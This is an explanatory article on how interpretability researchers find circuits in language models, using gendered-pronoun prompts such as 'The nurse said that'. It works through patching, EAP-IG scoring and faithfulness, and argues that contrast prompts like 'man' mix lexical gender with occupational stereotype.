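# What circuits found on stereotyped prompts actually compute

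## How a set of prompts yields a circuit

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain these predictions by what happens inside the network. One of the field's main products is the circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the people who found it, produces the model's behaviour on a particular task. Researchers have published circuits for many tasks, including comparing years, completing acronyms and choosing a gendered pronoun. To find a circuit, they run the model on a prompt set, which is a set of example inputs and expected outputs that represents the task, and work out which parts of the model matter on those examples.

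Many prompt sets for gender and nationality contain social stereotypes. When a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she", it may be matching a pronoun to a person or repeating the association of nursing with women. A circuit found using such prompts could do either or both. Most of the research on this problem concerns English, treats gender as binary and uses models of up to about ten billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by 2026 standards.

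The nurse prompt comes from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna et al., 2024), which uses GPT-2 small, a model with roughly 120 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Prompts about occupations are widely used, and this one is short enough to follow through the whole procedure.

### Inside the model

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here the tokens are "The", "nurse", "said" and "that". It turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, and passes the four vectors through twelve layers. Most circuit research describes these layers as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) does. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in. The stream is only a sum and does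 no processing of its own, but later components can read whatever earlier ones have added to it.

Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the arithmetic, leaving out a rescaling step. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

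and h″ enters the next layer. Carried through all the layers, this makes the final stream equal to the original token vectors plus everything that the attention and MLP parts have written along the way.

The attention part consists of attention heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small, which work in parallel and move information between positions. At "that", a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each position so far. Better matches get larger weights, and the weights sum to one. The head then writes the weighted sum of those positions' value vectors into the stream at "that". An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger number of units (neurons), applies a nonlinear function to them and shrinks the result back to the original size. According to Barez and colleagues, MLP layers often transform features or retrieve stored facts.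 Since an MLP layer at "that" has no access to the other three positions, the word "nurse" can influence the next word only through at least one attention head.

The model uses the stream at the last position to compute a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. It then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities.

Because the stream is a sum, the input to any component splits into separate contributions, one from each earlier component. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the token input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output. An edge from node u to node v represents u's contribution to v's input. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers but 32,491 edges, because every node can read from all earlier nodes and each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. A finer graph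 can use single MLP neurons as nodes. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

### Prompts, contrast prompts and a measure

Finding a circuit starts with choosing a task and writing prompts for it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) note in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the field has no formal specification of its tasks, which are human concepts, such as addition, represented by datasets. To study gendered pronouns, a researcher might fill the template "The … said that" with different occupations and record "she" or "he" as the expected answer for each. The model must give the expected answers fairly reliably for there to be a behaviour to explain.

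Each prompt then needs a contrast prompt (also called a corrupted or counterfactual prompt), an altered version that should lead to a different answer. Hanna and colleagues replaced the occupation with "man" or "woman". For example, they paired "The nurse said that" with "The man said that", after which the model favours "he". The two prompts normally have the same number of tokens, so a researcher can compare the model's activations, the vectors that its components output, position by position.

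The last ingredient is a measure of the output, usually the logit difference, which here is the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". Because the total in the probability formula cancels out, a logit difference of d makes "she" e^d times as probable as "he", or about twenty times at d = 3. If an intervention lowers the difference from 3 to 2, the model still answers "she", so the logit difference shows the loss but accuracy does not. However, the logit difference does not register a component that raises "she" and "he" equally, for example because it detects that a pronoun is due. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares methods for finding circuits, adopted the logit difference on the basis of earlier experiments but acknowledges that no choice is perfect.

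### Scoring the edges

To find out whether an edge matters, a researcher can patch it. Patching means replacing an internal activation with the one from another input and measuring how the output changes. Suppose u is an attention head and v a later MLP layer:

1. Run the model on "The man said that" and store the output of u.
2. Run it on "The nurse said that", but in the sum that v reads, put the stored output of u in place of the current one. Every other component that reads from u still gets the "nurse" version.
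3. Let the model finish and compare the logit difference with its normal value.

If the lead of "she" over "he" shrinks, the edge from u to v was carrying something that favoured "she".

Measuring the effect of patching each edge exactly takes a separate run per edge, which means more than 32,000 runs for each pair of prompts even in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates these effects instead. For an edge from u to v, it multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient, or slope, of the logit difference with respect to v's input. This scores all the edges with only a few passes through the model.

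The estimate is poor where the slope at one point is a bad guide to the whole step. A head that already gives nearly all its attention to "nurse" will hardly react to a small change in its input, so the slope there is close to zero, although a complete swap to the "man" activations might redirect the head altogether. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, deals with this by measuring the slope at several points between the two prompts and taking the average. Let z be the token vectors of the original prompt and z′ those of the contrast prompt, a(u) and a′(u) the output of u on each, L the output measure, and n the number of points. The score of an edge is then

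score(u → v) = (a′(u) − a(u)) · (1/n) · Σ ∂L/∂v, with the slope ∂L/∂v taken at the inputs z′ + (k/n)(z − z′) for k = 1, …, n

The score is the dot product of two vectors, which multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. The first vector is the change that the contrast prompt makes to what u writes. The second is the average sensitivity of the output to what v reads, as the input moves from the contrast prompt to the original in n equal steps, usually five. For an example with single numbers, suppose a head writes 2.0 on the nurse prompt and 0.5 on the man prompt, a change of −1.5, and the average slope is 0.4. The score is −0.6, so patching this edge should cut the lead of "she" by about 0.6 logits. An edge whose source writes the same thing on both prompts scores exactly zero, however much the model depends on it.

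The procedure then averages the scores over all the prompts in the set and, in its standard form, also sums them over token positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that an edge with a strong positive effect at one position and a strong negative effect at another can therefore get a total score near zero. When they prevented this cancellation on a name-prediction task in GPT-2 small, about 17% of the edges in the top 1% changed, compared with about 4% when they only changed the data sample.

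EAP-IG did best on average in the comparison that Mueller and colleagues ran in 2025, but it no longer leads their public ranking. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) overtook it with a method that learns by trial which edges to keep. Researchers still use EAP-IG. For example, *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) applied it to gender prompts in Olmo-7b and Llama-3.1-8b.

### Keeping the top edges and testing them

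Once every edge has a score, the researcher keeps the highest-scoring ones. Hanna and colleagues choose them greedily, starting at the output node and repeatedly adding the best-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit, so that every kept edge lies on a path to the output. The number of edges kept depends on how well the resulting circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Veloso and Schütze looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of that behaviour, and *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models of three to four billion parameters represent living things, used a threshold of 85%.

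To test the circuit on its own, researchers run the whole model with everything outside the circuit ablated. Ablation disables a component by replacing its signal. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three replacements: zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from another prompt. Using zero can disturb later components for reasons unrelated to the task, because they may rely on the normal average level of their input. With EAP-IG, the replacement usually comes from the contrast prompt. When the model runs on "The nurse said that", the circuit's edges then carry signals computed from that prompt, while all other edges carry the signals they had for "The man said that".

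The result is a score called faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour on a prompt set that the circuit reproduces:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference, G the full model, C the circuit, and ∅ the empty circuit, in which every edge is ablated. Suppose the full model's logit difference, "she" minus "he", is 3.0 on the nurse prompt. Patching every edge from "The man said that" makes the model behave as it would on that prompt, where the difference is −1.0, so m(∅) is −1.0. A circuit with a difference of 2.2 then has a faithfulness of (2.2 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.8, meaning it recovers four fifths of the distance between the empty circuit and the full model. Definitions vary between papers. Haklay and colleagues divide m(C) by m(G), which would give 0.73 here.

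Although the score is called a share, it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. A model may contain components that push against the right answer, and a circuit that omits them can prefer "she" more strongly than the model does. If m(C) were 3.4, for example, faithfulness would be 1.1. Faithfulness has no upper limit because the logit difference has none. The method of Arora and colleagues scores 5.6 on the public ranking, where the ranking score is roughly faithfulness averaged over circuits of many sizes, so its circuits separate the right answer from the wrong one far more widely than the intact models do. It is doubtful that this makes them better explanations. Faithfulness falls below 0 when a circuit does worse than no circuit at all. If m(C) were −1.4, the partial circuit would favour "he" even more than the contrast prompt does, and faithfulness would be −0.1. Rai and colleagues ran a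 circuit for arithmetic on prompts about which object is in which box, and it scored −0.17.

Faithfulness is the standard test for circuits, but Geng and colleagues found that it can give a higher score to the worse of two equally large circuits.

### The model case: indirect object identification

The best-known circuit in a language model is named after an abstract operation, indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave a higher probability to the indirect object than to the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

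Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output by patching and assembled a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. They describe it as a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Others use this signal to keep a later group, the name movers, from attending to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it into the output. Another group lowers the score of the right name, and omitting heads of this kind can push faithfulness above 1. For the ablations, the researchers used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, where no name is repeated and no answer stands out. The circuit alone kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

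That percentage shows only that the circuit reproduces the model's answers on these sentences. Wang and colleagues tested their claim about what the heads do separately. They checked, for example, whether the name movers copy names. In over 95% of cases, the name going into a name mover was among the five tokens its output favoured most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also predicted that if the model relies on detecting duplicates, repeating the indirect object as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence that repeated "John" instead did not cause this increase, so the added length does not explain it.

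EAP-IG, a standard method for finding circuits, takes prompts, contrast prompts and an output measure, and returns a list of edges. Barez and colleagues say that the dataset defines the capability, and that a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. The researcher chooses the circuit's name. A circuit found on "The nurse said that" and similar prompts would be equally faithful whether it was called "pronoun gender" or "occupational stereotype", because the name isn't part of the calculation. Faithfulness therefore can't justify choosing one name over the other.

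## What kinds of gender information the prompts contain

Whether a circuit should be called "pronoun gender" or "occupational stereotype" depends first on what gender information its prompts contain. English nouns don't have grammatical gender as French nouns do, but many still refer to or suggest women or men. Veloso and Schütze take two terms from linguistics to describe such nouns. A noun has lexical gender if being female or male is part of its meaning, as with "woman" and "man". It has social gender, which they and others in the field call stereotypical gender, if people merely associate it with women or men, as with "nurse" and "pilot". These associations can change over time and differ between cultures.

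A simple test of whether gender is part of a word's meaning is to deny the gender. "The waitress is a man" contradicts itself, but a reader can accept "The nurse is a man" without changing what "nurse" means.

Pronouns and first names can also carry gender. If a text has already referred to someone as "she", that determines which pronouns should follow. A name such as "Mary" doesn't describe the person who has it, but the circuit literature classes names, along with pronouns and lexically gendered nouns, as factual gender, as opposed to stereotypical gender.

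### Borderline cases

An occupation word can be gendered by definition, like "actress", or by stereotype, like "nurse". "Actor" is harder to classify because some speakers use it for everyone and others only for men. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses a word list with crowdsourced ratings between −1 and 1 on two scales, one for gender by definition and one for gender by stereotype. "Actress" is rated female on the first scale and "nurse" on the second. Both scales are continuous, so dividing the words into two groups requires choosing a cutoff. The paper's occupation prompts later became a standard test for circuit-finding methods.

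A word for an occupation doesn't acquire lexical gender just because most people in that occupation are of one sex. If nine in ten nurses were women, "she" would be a good guess for an unknown nurse, but the word "nurse" would fit the male nurses just as well. This would be true even if the share were 100%. Every pope on the official list has been a man, and the Church's rules admit only men, yet the legend of Pope Joan can call a woman "pope" without misusing the word.

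A high share of one gender in an occupation makes the guess more reliable. Stereotypical gender ranges from near-certainties to faint associations, and a prompt set that labels each occupation only as female or male hides the difference. An appendix to *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), the longer version of the study by Vig and colleagues, includes "photographer" and "poet" among the female professions. Few readers would guess a photographer's gender as confidently as a nurse's.

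A first name usually gives stronger evidence of gender than an occupation does, but the evidence is of a similar kind. "Mary is a man" would surprise most English speakers without contradicting anything. Some names, such as "Robin", are given to both sexes, and "Andrea" is usually a woman's name in English and a man's in Italian. Unlike occupations, names are often chosen partly to signal gender, so their link to gender is a convention and not a by-product of who does which job. Veloso and Schütze acknowledge that inferring gender from a name can be problematic or inaccurate, and say that they count names as factual because current research does. Under the denial test, names would not count as factual. A claim that a circuit handles factual gender is therefore better supported if the prompts contain "sister" than if they contain "Mary".

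These distinctions concern English and the people who speak it. In a language model's training text, "sister", "Mary" and "nurse" all tend to occur near certain pronouns, so the model's components may not separate them as a linguist would.

### In what sense "she" is correct

In circuit studies, the expected answer after "The nurse said that" is usually "she". But no pronoun is the only correct next word here, even if the noun has lexical gender. "The woman said that he was late" is good English, with "he" referring to someone else. Lexical gender limits which pronouns can refer to the woman, but it doesn't determine the next word. In a tag question, the pronoun has to refer to the subject, so only "she" fits after "The woman is nice, isn't". After "The nurse is nice, isn't", both "she" and "he" fit, because nothing in the sentence specifies the nurse's gender.

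"She" could still be called correct as a prediction, since a good predictor gives it a higher probability than "he" if it follows "The nurse said that" more often. In a worked example by Vig and colleagues, "she" gets 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a ratio of about seven to one, and other words share the remaining three quarters. These probabilities are a good prediction only if they match how often the words occur in that position, rather than exaggerating the difference.

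The logit difference doesn't show whether "she" is the right answer or only the likelier of two. A wider gap always scores higher, as if "she" were correct. The difference is about 2.0 in the example and would rise to 6.9 if the ratio grew to a thousand to one, although the prediction would almost certainly be worse.

Vig and colleagues themselves held the model to a different standard. They described the profession as ambiguous, called "she" the stereotypical candidate and "he" the anti-stereotypical one, and measured bias by the ratio

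y = p(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / p(stereotypical pronoun)

A perfectly unbiased model would have y = 1. For the nurse prompt, y is 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14. By this standard, neither pronoun is the correct answer, and a model that reliably prefers "she" is biased.

Even if a model gives "he" and "she" equal probability, there is still the question of how much the singular "they" should get. Vig and colleagues mention that it could get as much as each of the other pronouns, as much as both together, or all of the probability unless the person's preferred pronouns are known. If the text doesn't reveal the nurse's gender, "they" is the only one of the three pronouns that doesn't specify it. The models of the time rarely predicted it. On the prompt "The X said that", where X is a profession, a small distilled version of GPT-2 gave "they" a probability between 0.2% and 4.2%, depending on the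 profession, and "he" between 1.1% and 31.8%.

Even the low figures for "they" are hard to interpret, because the word may be plural. In "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", "they" can refer to the accountant's clients. Studies that compare only "she" with "he" avoid this problem, but the logit difference they measure would stay the same if a model moved most of its probability to "they" and kept the ratio of "she" to "he" unchanged.

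Finally, the expected answer may be the one the model favours. A circuit should explain what a model does, whether or not the model is right, and the label then only sets which direction counts as positive. This is a consistent way to study a bias, but it treats "she" after "sister" and "she" after "nurse" as the same kind of success. If a researcher then writes that a circuit recovers the model's "performance", the word means only agreement with the model.

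### The occupation templates

The occupation prompts are adapted from experiments on coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions refer to the same person. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu et al., 2018) lists sentences for these experiments, such as "The [OCCUPATION] ate because he was hungry", that already contain the pronoun. Vig and colleagues used templates that stop at "because", which makes the pronoun a natural next word, and added others with different conjunctions for variety. Since the original list has only "because", "The nurse said that" must be one of the additions.

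The occupations and their ratings come from 2016 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on gender bias in word vectors. Vig and colleagues kept the 169 occupations that GPT-2 reads as a single token and combined them with 17 templates to make 2,873 prompts. They excluded words that are gendered by definition from their main measure of bias, including "actress", "nun" and "waitress". They therefore separated lexical from stereotypical gender among the occupations, but they reintroduced lexical gender in the contrast prompts. There they replaced each occupation with a noun whose lexical gender goes against the stereotype, so that "nurse" became "man" and "doctor" became "woman".

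Their main measure, the total effect, compares the ratio y on the two prompts:

total effect = y(contrast prompt) / y(original prompt) − 1

After "The man said that", the model in the example gives "he" a probability of 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, so y is about 13.1. The total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or 92.6, which means that replacing "nurse" with "man" makes the odds of "he" against "she" about 94 times as high. The total effect depends on how the model responds to "man" as well as to "nurse".

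To locate the effect inside the model, Vig and colleagues patched neurons at the position of "nurse" with their values from the "man" prompt. They call the resulting change in y the indirect effect.

The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in the largest version (1.5 billion parameters). It was 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, so the effect comes from training. Changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them, and most of these were in the token embeddings (the initial token vectors) and the first layer. Vig and colleagues concluded that gender bias is concentrated in a small part of the model.

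The experiment supports a concentrated difference between the occupation words and "man" or "woman", but it is less clear how much of that difference is stereotype. The best evidence that stereotypes contribute is that occupations rated by crowdworkers as more strongly associated with one gender tended to have larger effects, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.45 depending on the model (using the logarithm of the effect). Because all occupations with the same stereotype have the same contrast noun, differences between them must come from the occupations themselves. Vig and colleagues added the definitional and stereotypical ratings together, so the correlation doesn't completely isolate stereotypes, though it should come close if words that are gendered by definition were already excluded. A correlation of about 0.4 also leaves most of the variation unexplained.

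Vig and colleagues repeated the experiment with "person" as the contrast noun and "they" as the pronoun of interest. The average total effect in GPT-2 small fell to 7.5. Of the 100 neurons with the largest indirect effects, only about 30 were in the embeddings and the first layer, and the rest were spread over later layers. They see this as a sign that the embeddings contain little gender-neutral information. The location of "gender bias" in a single model therefore shifted when the contrast noun and the pronoun changed. They acknowledged that the study covers only English, relies mainly on two genders and uses a small set of constructed sentences, and they warned that the findings could mislead researchers who apply them to other languages or phenomena.

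### Names instead of occupations

In 2023, Mathwin and colleagues looked for the circuit GPT-2 small uses to supply the pronoun in rhetorical questions such as "Mary is nice, isn't". They chose prompts without occupational stereotypes, and Veloso and Schütze cite them for treating names as factual gender. They combined an automatic circuit search with exploratory analysis and identified the broad structure of a circuit, which they presented as preliminary.

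In these prompts, unlike in "The nurse said that", the pronoun has to refer to the subject, and the answer doesn't depend on who usually does a certain job. English speakers would also agree on the answer for most common names. But the sentence contains no clue to gender except the name, so the model must have learned from its training text that "Mary" goes with "she". A circuit found on such prompts may retrieve the usual gender of a name, match a pronoun to a person whose gender is already known, or do both. These prompts can't separate the two steps.

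### From a measure of bias to an answer key

For several years, researchers who used prompts like "The nurse said that" still treated a preference for the stereotypical pronoun as a fault. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, uses this prompt to explain how to measure whether a model stereotypes nurses as female, by comparing "she" with "he" or "they". Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) used three methods to find the components responsible for gender bias in GPT-2 small. They called the bias undesirable and wanted tools to change it without harming the model's general abilities.

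Researchers who develop circuit-finding methods need a behaviour that the model shows reliably and a pair of words to compare. The occupation prompts provide both. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues used them to test how well a circuit preserves a model's behaviour. A bias is as legitimate a test case for this purpose as arithmetic, provided that the conclusions are only about the method.

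*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026), which is about finding a circuit for a single prompt, uses the task in both ways. One experiment compares two procedures for assembling a circuit from its edge scores, using gender bias, indirect object identification and year comparison as test tasks. The procedures did about equally well. Another experiment studies the bias itself. Wu and Barez started from 986 of the occupation prompts and kept only the 50 on which GPT-2 small favoured the stereotypical pronoun by more than 50 percentage points. That cutoff is very strict, so the small number of prompts that met it doesn't mean the model is nearly free of bias. In the worked example by Vig and colleagues, the gap after "The nurse said that" is only 19 points, even though the stereotypical pronoun is seven times as likely as the other.

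For each selected prompt, Wu and Barez searched for circuits using the prompt and nine paraphrases, and kept the 32 prompts for which at least one circuit closely matched the model's output. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, to find gender-related features in the circuits, and set these to zero. Zeroing the features from each prompt's most faithful circuit reduced the logit difference between the two pronouns by 0.81 on average, compared with 0.23 for the least faithful circuit. Even with the most faithful circuits, the gap in probability shrank by only about 6 points from an average of 54, so most of the preference remained. Wu and Barez judge circuits by how well they reproduce this preference, but they call it a bias and don't present the stereotypical pronoun as correct.

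Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, format and score their gender-bias task like a factual one, with the stereotypical pronoun in place of a correct answer. They propose a method that finds circuits by comparing gradients across paraphrases of a prompt, without needing contrast prompts for the search, and test it on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and a model of similar size. In their country–capital task, the prompt "Ashgabat, the capital of" has the clean answer "Turkmenistan", where "clean" means the answer to the original prompt rather than to the contrast prompt. In the gender-bias task, "The photographer wished that" has the clean answer "she", and the contrast prompt, "The man wished that", has the answer "he". Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that the clean answer reflects the stereotypical gender of the occupation.

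The rules for writing paraphrases treat the stereotyped pronoun as the correct answer. A paraphrase may say "Apparently, the photographer wished that", but the words around the occupation must not include "he", "she", "man" or "woman", because they could give the answer away. A word like "woman" would usually be the best evidence of which pronoun to use, but this test requires the model to get "she" from "photographer" alone. The same ban applies to a separate pronoun task with names, such as "After the long meeting, Ronald said that", whose contrast prompt replaces "Ronald" with "Amy". The ban is easier to justify in that task, because the name conventionally indicates which pronoun to use.

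The origin of the prompts has also become harder to trace. The sentences in the gender-bias task have the same form as those of Vig and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues say they are in the spirit of two other bias tests, WinoBias and StereoSet. Zhang and colleagues mention the Vig study when discussing the task that uses names, although that study's prompts were about occupations. A reader who follows these references may not learn that Vig and colleagues, who introduced the occupation prompts, regarded equal odds as the ideal.

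To evaluate their method, Zhang and colleagues ranked the attention heads by importance, replaced the activations of the top ones with those from the contrast prompt, and measured how quickly the preference for the clean answer disappeared. On the gender-bias task, replacing the activations of the ten heads their method ranked highest removed more of this preference than doing the same with the top ten from each of three versions of edge attribution patching. This is evidence that the method finds heads that matter for choosing "she" over "he" on these prompts. It doesn't show whether the same heads are also needed after "The woman wished that", where "she" follows from the meaning of the noun.

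A stereotype can even be phrased as a factual question. One item in Veloso and Schütze's benchmark reads "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:", with "Female" as the expected output. They label such items as stereotypical and keep them in separate subsets, so users can tell them apart from questions about a sister.

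## What the contrast prompt isolates

If "she" is counted as the correct answer after "The nurse said that", the contrast prompt determines which differences between inputs the circuit has to explain, because patching shows no effect for a component that writes the same thing on both prompts.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates how the contrast prompt determines which components patching finds. Its first example is the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian translation locates those that register the language. In another example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden.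 It does not find the components that determine that the answer should be a country, although the model needs those too.

The same applies to indirect object identification, with prompts such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Replacing the second "John" with "Alice" removes the repetition, so patching can find the components that detect a repeated name. Replacing it with "Mary" still leaves a repeated name. A component that registers only that some name is repeated, not which one, then has the same output on both prompts, so patching it has no effect.

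*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, notes, citing earlier work, that the contrast prompt "essentially defines the task". It therefore uses two contrasts. One changes the symbol of the correct option, and the other changes its content.

### A worked example

The following example is invented, and real models don't follow such a simple formula. Suppose that after "The … said that", a model's score for "she" minus its score for "he" is

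score = 4L + 2S

L is the lexical gender of the noun and S its stereotypical gender. Both run from −1 (male) to 1 (female).

| Noun | L | S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| nurse | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a neutral occupation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| mechanic | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| man | −1 | 0 | −4 |

Suppose also that the model has three relevant components. One carries only lexical gender, another carries only stereotypical gender, and a later read-out component turns both into a preference for a pronoun. The next table shows how far the score falls when a researcher patches each component from the contrast prompt.

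| Prompt and contrast | Score | Lexical component | Stereotype component | Read-out component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse → man | 2 to −4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| nurse → mechanic | 2 to −2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| nurse → neutral occupation | 2 to 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| woman → man | 4 to −4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Replacing "nurse" with "man" removes a female stereotype, which accounts for 2 points of the effect, and adds male lexical gender, which accounts for the other 4. Two thirds of the effect is therefore lexical, even though the prompt is about a nurse. Replacing "nurse" with "mechanic" or a neutral occupation changes only the stereotype, and replacing "woman" with "man" changes only lexical gender.

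The read-out component appears in the circuit found with every contrast. A researcher looking for a stereotype circuit with "nurse" and "mechanic" will find this component, and so will one looking for a factual gender circuit with "woman" and "man". Its presence in the first circuit doesn't make it a stereotype component, and disabling it would also damage the model's ability to follow "woman" with "she".

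### What a "gender bias circuit" can contain

The gender-bias task in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* uses the contrast from the first row. A circuit found this way can contain components that carry stereotypes, components that carry lexical gender and components that process both, and the edge scores don't distinguish between these three kinds.

The lexical component in the example doesn't contribute to the model's answer on the nurse prompt. "Nurse" has no lexical gender, so the component writes 0 there, and the whole preference for "she" comes from the stereotype. The component gets 4 points of credit because of what it writes after "man", so the score shows only that it could change the pronoun if it received a different noun.

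Faithfulness has the same problem, because its scale also depends on the contrast prompt. Consider a circuit that keeps the lexical and read-out components but leaves out the stereotype component. On the nurse prompt, the missing component takes its value from the "man" prompt, which is 0. The score is then 0, so the circuit has no preference between "she" and "he". Its faithfulness is nevertheless

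(0 − (−4)) / (2 − (−4)) = 0.67

If lexical gender had a weight of 12 instead of 4, faithfulness would be 12/14, or 0.86. That would exceed the 85% target in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, even though the circuit would contain no stereotype component and show no bias.

The size of this effect in a real model depends on how strongly the model reacts to "man". In the worked example by Vig and colleagues, the logit difference is about 2.0 after "The nurse said that" and −2.6 after "The man said that". A circuit that made the two pronouns equally likely would have a faithfulness of 2.6/4.6, or about 0.57, so a circuit could recover more than half of the difference between the empty circuit and the full model and still favor "he". Heimersheim and Nanda warn of a related false positive. The model usually prefers the wrong answer on the contrast prompt, so any patch that merely damages the model and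 evens out its predictions will appear to partly restore the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues say that their contrast between "The photographer" and "The man" isolates the occupation's effect on the predicted pronoun. In the invented example it would not, because the prediction also depends on the lexical gender of "man". Their paper also says that the two prompts must differ only in the feature that matters for the task, since otherwise the change in activations mixes the intended change with incidental ones. If that feature is stereotypical gender, "photographer" and "man" break this rule. Their search method doesn't use contrast prompts, so the problem affects the test they use to compare methods but not the search itself.

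A contrast that changes only the noun can't reveal a component that adds the same amount on every prompt, so a constant bias can't appear in such a circuit. Suppose the model gives "he" an extra point after every noun, so that the formula becomes 4L + 2S − 1. The score for "nurse" falls to 1 and the score for "man" to −5, but the difference is still 6. Most people would call this general preference for "he" a gender bias, and it would also be one by the standard of equal odds that Vig and colleagues used.

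### The case for "man" and "woman"

"The man said that" is a good contrast prompt because it is an ordinary sentence with the same structure as the original and reliably leads the model to the opposite pronoun. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend contrast prompts over ablation with zeros or averages, partly because activations from a real sentence tend to keep the model closer to its normal operation. Adding random noise to the token vectors instead would blur the word "nurse", but, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) points out, it doesn't supply a definite opposite answer, such as "he", for comparison.

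These arguments favour "man" over noise or zeros, but "The mechanic said that" is just as natural. The advantage of "man" over "mechanic" is a stronger signal, 6 points instead of 4 in the example. A stronger signal makes it easier to rank thousands of edges, especially for occupations with weak stereotypes. But the extra strength comes from lexical gender. If "photographer" has a stereotypical gender of only 0.2, its score is 0.4, and changing it to "man" moves the score by 4.4 points. Lexical gender accounts for 4 of these, or 91%. The "man" contrast therefore reveals least about the stereotype when the stereotype is weak, which is also when the stronger signal is most useful.

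A better argument for the contrast is that the model may use a stereotype only when the noun has no lexical gender. A component that detects whether a noun has lexical gender would produce different outputs for "nurse" and "man" but the same output for "nurse" and "mechanic". Comparing two occupations would miss this component, and a full explanation of why the model predicts "she" after "nurse" should include it.

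It can be difficult to choose occupations to contrast, because they need opposite stereotypes of similar strength, or one of them has to be neutral for the model being studied. "Nurse" and "mechanic" also differ in their associations with hospitals and engines, but this matters only where it affects the choice of pronoun.

Researchers can use several contrasts instead of picking one. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making narrow changes to explore what each component tracks, and using a wide range of prompts that vary everything in the hypothesis to confirm a circuit. For the nurse prompt, a researcher could compare the scores under "man", "mechanic" and a neutral occupation. In the invented example, this would separate the lexical component, which gets credit only under "man", from the stereotype component. Showing whether the read-out component serves one kind of gender or both would also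 require prompts such as "The woman said that".

### Averages in place of a contrast prompt

Haklay and colleagues looked for a circuit in Llama-3-8B without choosing a contrast prompt. They used WinoBias, a 2018 test of gender bias in coreference resolution, with sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them". They added "The pronoun she refers to the", so that the model has to continue with an occupation. The right answer is "doctor", because someone who gives apples away is more likely to have too many, but the gender stereotype favours "nurse".

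Exchanging the two occupations, changing "she" to "he", or doing both gives four versions of each sentence, counting the original. Two are pro-stereotypical and two are counter-stereotypical. Any version could serve as the contrast for another, but the choice affects which components get credit. Changing only the pronoun leaves "doctor" as the right answer, so a component that works out who had too many apples could produce much the same output on both prompts and get little credit. Exchanging only the occupations keeps "she" and makes "nurse" the right answer, so a component that carries only the pronoun's gender would get little credit.

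Haklay and colleagues argue that any one of these contrasts would isolate "only some bias-specific subcircuit" of the full coreference circuit, so they replaced activations with an average over 16 examples covering all four versions. A component can then get credit for anything that makes its output on the current prompt differ from the average, whether that is the pronoun, the occupations or their order.

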